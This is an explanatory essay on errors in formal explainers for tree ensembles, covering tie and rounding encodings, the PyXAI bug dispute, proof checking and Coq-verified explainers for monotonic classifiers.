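With no explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, per output. Describing the pattern of the NOT gates takes another 15 bits and reduces the total surprise by barely more than that, because the pattern makes the two halves only slightly more likely to disagree. Describing the last pattern takes seven bits and removes all remaining surprise. Together, the patterns show that the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half, so one of the two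 is always TRUE.

In this example, the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general. The outputs of a well-designed cryptographic hash function look random, and there may be no better explanation than to treat them as random. Under the same accounting, a lookup table is acceptable if a network has memorised some facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

The totals depend on which alternatives we count. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds one bit because it could only have been an AND or an OR. With ten equally likely types of gate, it would add 3.3 bits. Choosing the alternatives is easy for a circuit generated at random from known options, but less obvious for the weights of a trained network.

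A heuristic argument can also be wrong without any warning. Suppose the two halves of ARC's circuit were identical instead of opposite. Someone who had noticed only the final OR gate would still estimate that 75% of the outputs are TRUE. But the OR of two identical values is that same value, so the real share would be the same as for one half, typically around 50%. A proved lower bound can be too low to be useful, but it can't overstate the accuracy in this way. According to the research overview *Heuristic explanations*, this work currently aims to develop estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling.

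## Errors in the formal tools themselves

A proved bound can't overstate a network's accuracy if the proof concerns the right network and the program that produced the proof has no errors. Proofs of explanations depend on the same conditions. When a solver finds no counterexample, a user can rely on the result only if the definition of an explanation is the one the user expects, the constraints describe the model correctly, the solver works correctly, and the encoded model makes the same predictions as the one in use.

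### Ties, votes and rounding

Tied votes are easy to encode incorrectly. Suppose a bank's random forest has two trees. One votes for a loan if the applicant has collateral, the other if the applicant has a job, and the bank's software refuses the loan if the vote is tied. An applicant with both gets a loan, and the only minimal sufficient set contains both features. If a programmer writes the constraints so that a tie counts as a yes, the solver will prove that collateral alone is sufficient. The proof is valid for those constraints, but the bank refuses people who have collateral and no job. The reverse mistake is less serious. If the bank grants loans on a tie but the constraints count a tie as a no, the explanation lists two features that are sufficient together, although one would be enough.

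*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) resolves tied votes in favour of the class listed first. A rival listed before the predicted class therefore only has to match its votes, while a rival listed after it needs at least one more. The paper also gives a simplified rule for two classes. When the model predicts the second class, the first class takes over once it has at least half of the votes, rounded down. This is correct for four trees, where two votes make a tie, but with three trees it would let the first class win with one vote against two. The error may be only in the paper and not in the code, and it would produce false counterexamples and overlong explanations rather than false guarantees. Another sentence in the paper could do more harm if someone implemented it literally. It accepts an explanation if at least one rival class is certain to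 lose, but every rival must be certain to lose, as the paper's own algorithm correctly requires.

Forests also differ in how they combine their trees' outputs. In majority voting, each tree casts one vote, while the popular library Scikit-learn averages the class probabilities stored in the trees' leaves. Izza and colleagues present the same small forest for iris flowers in both versions. The table shows this forest applied to a flower with sepal length 5, sepal width 3, petal length 5 and petal width 1.

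| | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | setosa |
| Tree 2 | 0 | 0.166 | 0.833 | virginica |
| Tree 3 | 0 | 0.904 | 0.095 | versicolor |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.070 | 0.928 | three-way tie |

Under majority voting, the tie goes to setosa, the first class, whereas averaging gives versicolor. If the deployed forest averages, an explainer that encodes majority voting would explain a prediction the forest doesn't make.

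PyXAI is a library of exact explanation methods for tree-based models, built by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues. Its *Release Notes* record a mismatch with XGBoost that reached users. XGBoost adds a starting value, called the base score, to the total of its trees' scores. Versions of XGBoost after 1.7.3 stored this value differently, and PyXAI gave wrong predictions and explanations for their models until its own version 2.0.0 fixed this. With two classes, the base score is a probability p, which enters the total as ln(p/(1 − p)), so a base score of 0.2 contributes −1.39. If the trees add up to 1, the model's total is −0.39 and the answer is no, but an encoding without the base score would answer yes. Comparing the encoded model's predictions with the original's on a few hundred inputs would probably catch such an error, because a wrong constant shifts every total. A wrong rule for ties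 is easier to miss, since the sample may contain no tie.

Rounding causes smaller differences. A solver such as Z3 adds up the scores exactly, whereas deployed software keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. One class gets 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from its trees, in that order, and the total rounds back to 1.00 after each small score is added. The rival class gets 0.003, 0.004 and 1.00. Its small scores first add up to 0.007, so the final total rounds to 1.01. The exact totals are 1.008 and 1.007, so the solver picks the first class and the computer picks the second.

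Real software keeps many more digits, so rounding can only reverse a near-tie. The animal model's published scores have four decimals, so one class's lead over another can be off by at most 0.0001. Both of the pit viper's minimal sufficient sets guarantee a lead of at least 0.0092, so rounding can't affect them. The danger is greater in a large ensemble, because deletion frees features until the prediction only just holds. A tester can guard against this by making the solver reject any lead smaller than the largest possible rounding error, though the explanation may then need an extra feature.

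### The dispute over PyXAI

Audemard and colleagues describe PyXAI's explanations as faithful, meaning that they reflect the model's exact behaviour. In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this claim in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* and reported incorrect explanations from PyXAI on most of the data sets they examined.

The critics checked PyXAI's output against the definitions of minimal sufficient sets and contrastive explanations in terms of features. In their results, they distinguish explanations that are not sufficient from those that are sufficient but not minimal, and they make a similar distinction for contrastive explanations.

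The developers replied in PyXAI's *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. They confirmed one bug in how PyXAI applied the rule for ties in random forests with two classes. It had made some explanations wrong, and they corrected it in version 1.1.1. They also argued that such cases did not look frequent and would probably be rarer with more trees. That is plausible, because the bug produces a false guarantee only if the worst input that matches an explanation is an exact tie, and with more trees the result for that input has more possible values. An odd number of trees rules out ties between two classes.

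The developers attributed most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds explanations from the yes-or-no conditions in the trees, such as "age > 30", rather than by holding features at the instance's values. It uses a domain theory to link these conditions.

#### One patient, two definitions

The developers' example has a numerical feature A and a yes-or-no feature B. The model's answer is positive if

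(A > 5 and not A > 30) or (A > 5 and not B).

The instance has A = 25 and B false, so the answer is positive. If an explanation is a set of features, A alone is sufficient, because any input with A = 25 meets the first half of the formula. B alone is not sufficient, because the answer is negative when B is false and A = 3. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore A, and the explanation is "A = 25".

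If an explanation is a set of conditions, the available conditions are A > 5, not A > 30, and not B. No single condition guarantees the answer, but two of the three possible pairs do.

| Definition | Explanation | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Features | A = 25 | A is exactly 25, B is anything |
| Conditions | A > 5 and not A > 30 | A is above 5 and at most 30, B is anything |
| Conditions | A > 5 and not B | A is above 5, B is false |

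All three explanations are true of the model, and each is minimal by its own definition. The pair about A alone is more general than "A = 25". The other pair covers more values of A but excludes inputs where B is true, so neither it nor "A = 25" is more general than the other. A checker that considers only which features occur in the pair that includes B will find that A is enough and report B as unnecessary.

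In the developers' medical version of the example, A is a patient's age, B records a vaccination, and a positive answer recommends a drug. A doctor may find nothing wrong with giving the drug to a 25-year-old, but "older than 5" shows that the model would also recommend it for a six-year-old, which may contradict what the doctor knows. The critics' group can also show this by widening the value 25 to a range, which gives "above 5 and at most 30". Widening doesn't produce the explanation that involves B, because B isn't in the minimal set of features.

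The difference matters more for contrastive explanations. In terms of features, the only one is A, from which the patient learns that a different age could change the answer, but not which age. An age of 26, for example, would not change it. In terms of conditions, there are two: A falls to 5 or below, or A rises above 30 and B becomes true. Only the second is possible for a 25-year-old, who can wait a little over five years and get vaccinated. The feature-based check would again flag this second explanation, because it involves both features and A alone is enough.

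#### What the definitions can excuse

A change of definition can account for unnecessary features in an explanation, but not for a false guarantee. If a set of conditions guarantees the prediction, the features in those conditions are also sufficient, because any input that shares the instance's values for them meets the conditions. A counterexample to that set of features therefore means the conditions were not sufficient either, unless the domain theory excludes that input. This fits the developers' account, in which the confirmed bug explains the insufficient sets and the definitions mainly explain the sets that are not minimal.

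The developers have a good defence for most of the discrepancies, but their description of the tool contributed to some of the confusion. In the 2024 paper on the tool, Audemard and colleagues wrote that irredundant explanations contain no unnecessary "characteristics of the input instance". In their reply, the developers say that the explanations are based on the conditions in the trees and "not on the characteristics of the instance". A user who had read only the 2024 paper could reasonably have expected the tool to use the definition that the critics tested.

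The critics had also printed plainly false contrastive explanations for a random forest and for boosted trees. The PyXAI developers say the tool doesn't return these once the user supplies the domain theory, "as it should be". But the theory is optional, and a small forest shows what can happen without it. Suppose one tree votes yes if A > 5, another votes yes unless A > 30, and a third votes yes unless B is true. The majority decides, and the instance again has A = 25 and B false.

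If the solver treats "A > 5" and "A > 30" as unrelated conditions, it can make the first false and the second true at once, even though no number is both at most 5 and above 30. Two trees then vote no, and the tool wrongly reports that changing A alone can reverse the prediction. Changing A can switch only one tree's vote to no, so the prediction changes only if B changes too.

Leaving out the theory can make a contrastive explanation false, but it can only make a sufficient set longer than necessary. In this forest, "not B" is enough for a yes, because A can turn at most one of the other two votes into a no. A solver that allows the impossible combination will add one of the conditions on A to the set.

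### Evidence that anyone can run

A counterexample is easier to trust than a claim that none exists, because anyone can check it without trusting the program that found it. They can confirm that the input matches the explanation, submit it to the deployed model and read the prediction. The deployed model applies its own rules for ties and rounding, so this test also avoids any error in the encoding. If the prediction doesn't change, the constraints or the solver contain an error. If it does, the only remaining question is whether the input should count.

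A formal tool's claim that a sufficient set is minimal rests on evidence of this kind. Deletion finds counterexamples that show no feature in the set can be dropped, so the program only needs to save them. For a contrastive explanation, a single input shows that changing the listed features can alter the prediction.

Testing inputs cannot establish that a set of features is sufficient, or that no smaller change would alter a prediction, unless every possible input is tested. Izza and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of features is a minimal sufficient set for a random forest is as hard as any problem that combines a question of whether a solution exists with a question of whether none exists. To establish that none exists, a user has to rely on every step from the definition to the solver.

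Someone can repeat that part of the check with a different program, preferably one whose encoding other people wrote, since programs that share an encoding also share its errors. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) presents a method that could be used to check PyXAI's results, with a different kind of solver based on logic rules. When finding a single contrastive explanation of a random forest, the method finished in all cases, compared with 60.8% for PyXAI. When finding all contrastive explanations, it finished in 6.4% of cases, compared with 42.6% for PyXAI.

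Two correct tools may return different minimal sets for the same instance, so a difference between single answers doesn't show that either tool is wrong. But if both tools use the same definition and list every minimal set, their lists must be identical. The 2026 paper compares the average number of explanations that each tool found, but the averages can cover different instances, so they don't show whether either tool is correct.

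### Proofs that a program can check

Where a solver writes out a proof that no counterexample exists, a much simpler program can check it. Take a bank that grants a loan to anyone with collateral, and the explanation "collateral". The constraints for a counterexample are:

1. the applicant has collateral;
2. if the applicant has collateral, the bank grants the loan;
3. the bank does not grant the loan.

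The first two lines imply that the bank grants the loan, which contradicts the third. This proof has one step, while a proof for a large ensemble may have millions. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier lines, regardless of how the solver found it.

Such proofs matter more as explainers become more complex. To save time, Izza and colleagues store contradictions found in earlier solver calls, reuse them in later calls and stop an optimisation as soon as the answer is clear. Each shortcut adds code that could contain mistakes. Checking the proof would expose a false conclusion whichever shortcut caused it, but it can't show that the constraints are correct. In the example of the bank with two trees, a solver using the wrong rule for ties could produce a valid proof that collateral is sufficient.

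### Explainers verified in a proof assistant

A proof about the explainer itself can cover more of the chain. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that an algorithm for explaining *monotonic* classifiers is correct. In such a classifier, increasing a feature while the others stay the same never lowers the prediction. They wrote the proof in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

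*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the algorithm, which needs neither a solver nor an encoding. The algorithm keeps two inputs, one low and one high, which both start as copies of the instance. To test a feature, it sets that feature to its lowest possible value in the low input and its highest in the high input, then runs the model on both. If the predictions agree, every input in between must get the same prediction, so the feature can stay free. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the feature's original value in both inputs.

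Suppose a bank adds up points for income (0 to 10), savings (0 to 10) and years as a customer (0 to 3), and grants a loan if the total is at least 10. An applicant has 8, 7 and 2 points.

| Feature tested | Low input | High input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| years | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, loan | 8 + 7 + 3 = 18, loan | goes |
| savings | 8 + 0 + 0 = 8, no loan | 8 + 10 + 3 = 21, loan | stays |
| income | 0 + 7 + 0 = 7, no loan | 10 + 7 + 3 = 20, loan | stays |

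The explanation consists of income and savings. According to *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021), the computing time grows in proportion to the time the classifier takes to run. Because the algorithm queries the deployed model directly, it avoids encoding errors such as a wrong rule for ties or a missing base score. However, the proof depends on the model being monotonic. If the bank's software accepted applicants with very low or very high savings but refused those with middling savings, the two extreme inputs could get the same answer while an input between them got a different one.

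Hurault and Marques-Silva also proved that the algorithm works for a larger family they call stable classifiers, and generated a working program from the proofs. This avoids the usual gap between an algorithm proved correct on paper and code written separately. Users still have to trust Coq, the step that turns proofs into code, and the definition behind the proof. Two verified explainers with different definitions, one based on features and the other on conditions, could give the 25-year-old patient different explanations, each with a valid proof.

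Verified explainers still cover few kinds of model. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) described the certification of explanations as initial work limited to monotonic classifiers, and left other models to future research. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) moved from computing one explanation to listing multiple explanations, again for monotonic classifiers. A programmer who publishes as rozlynd is developing *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, a program with a correctness proof in Coq. It targets random forests, the kind of model in which PyXAI mishandled ties. The project is unfinished, and the program so far evaluates only a forest written into its own source code.
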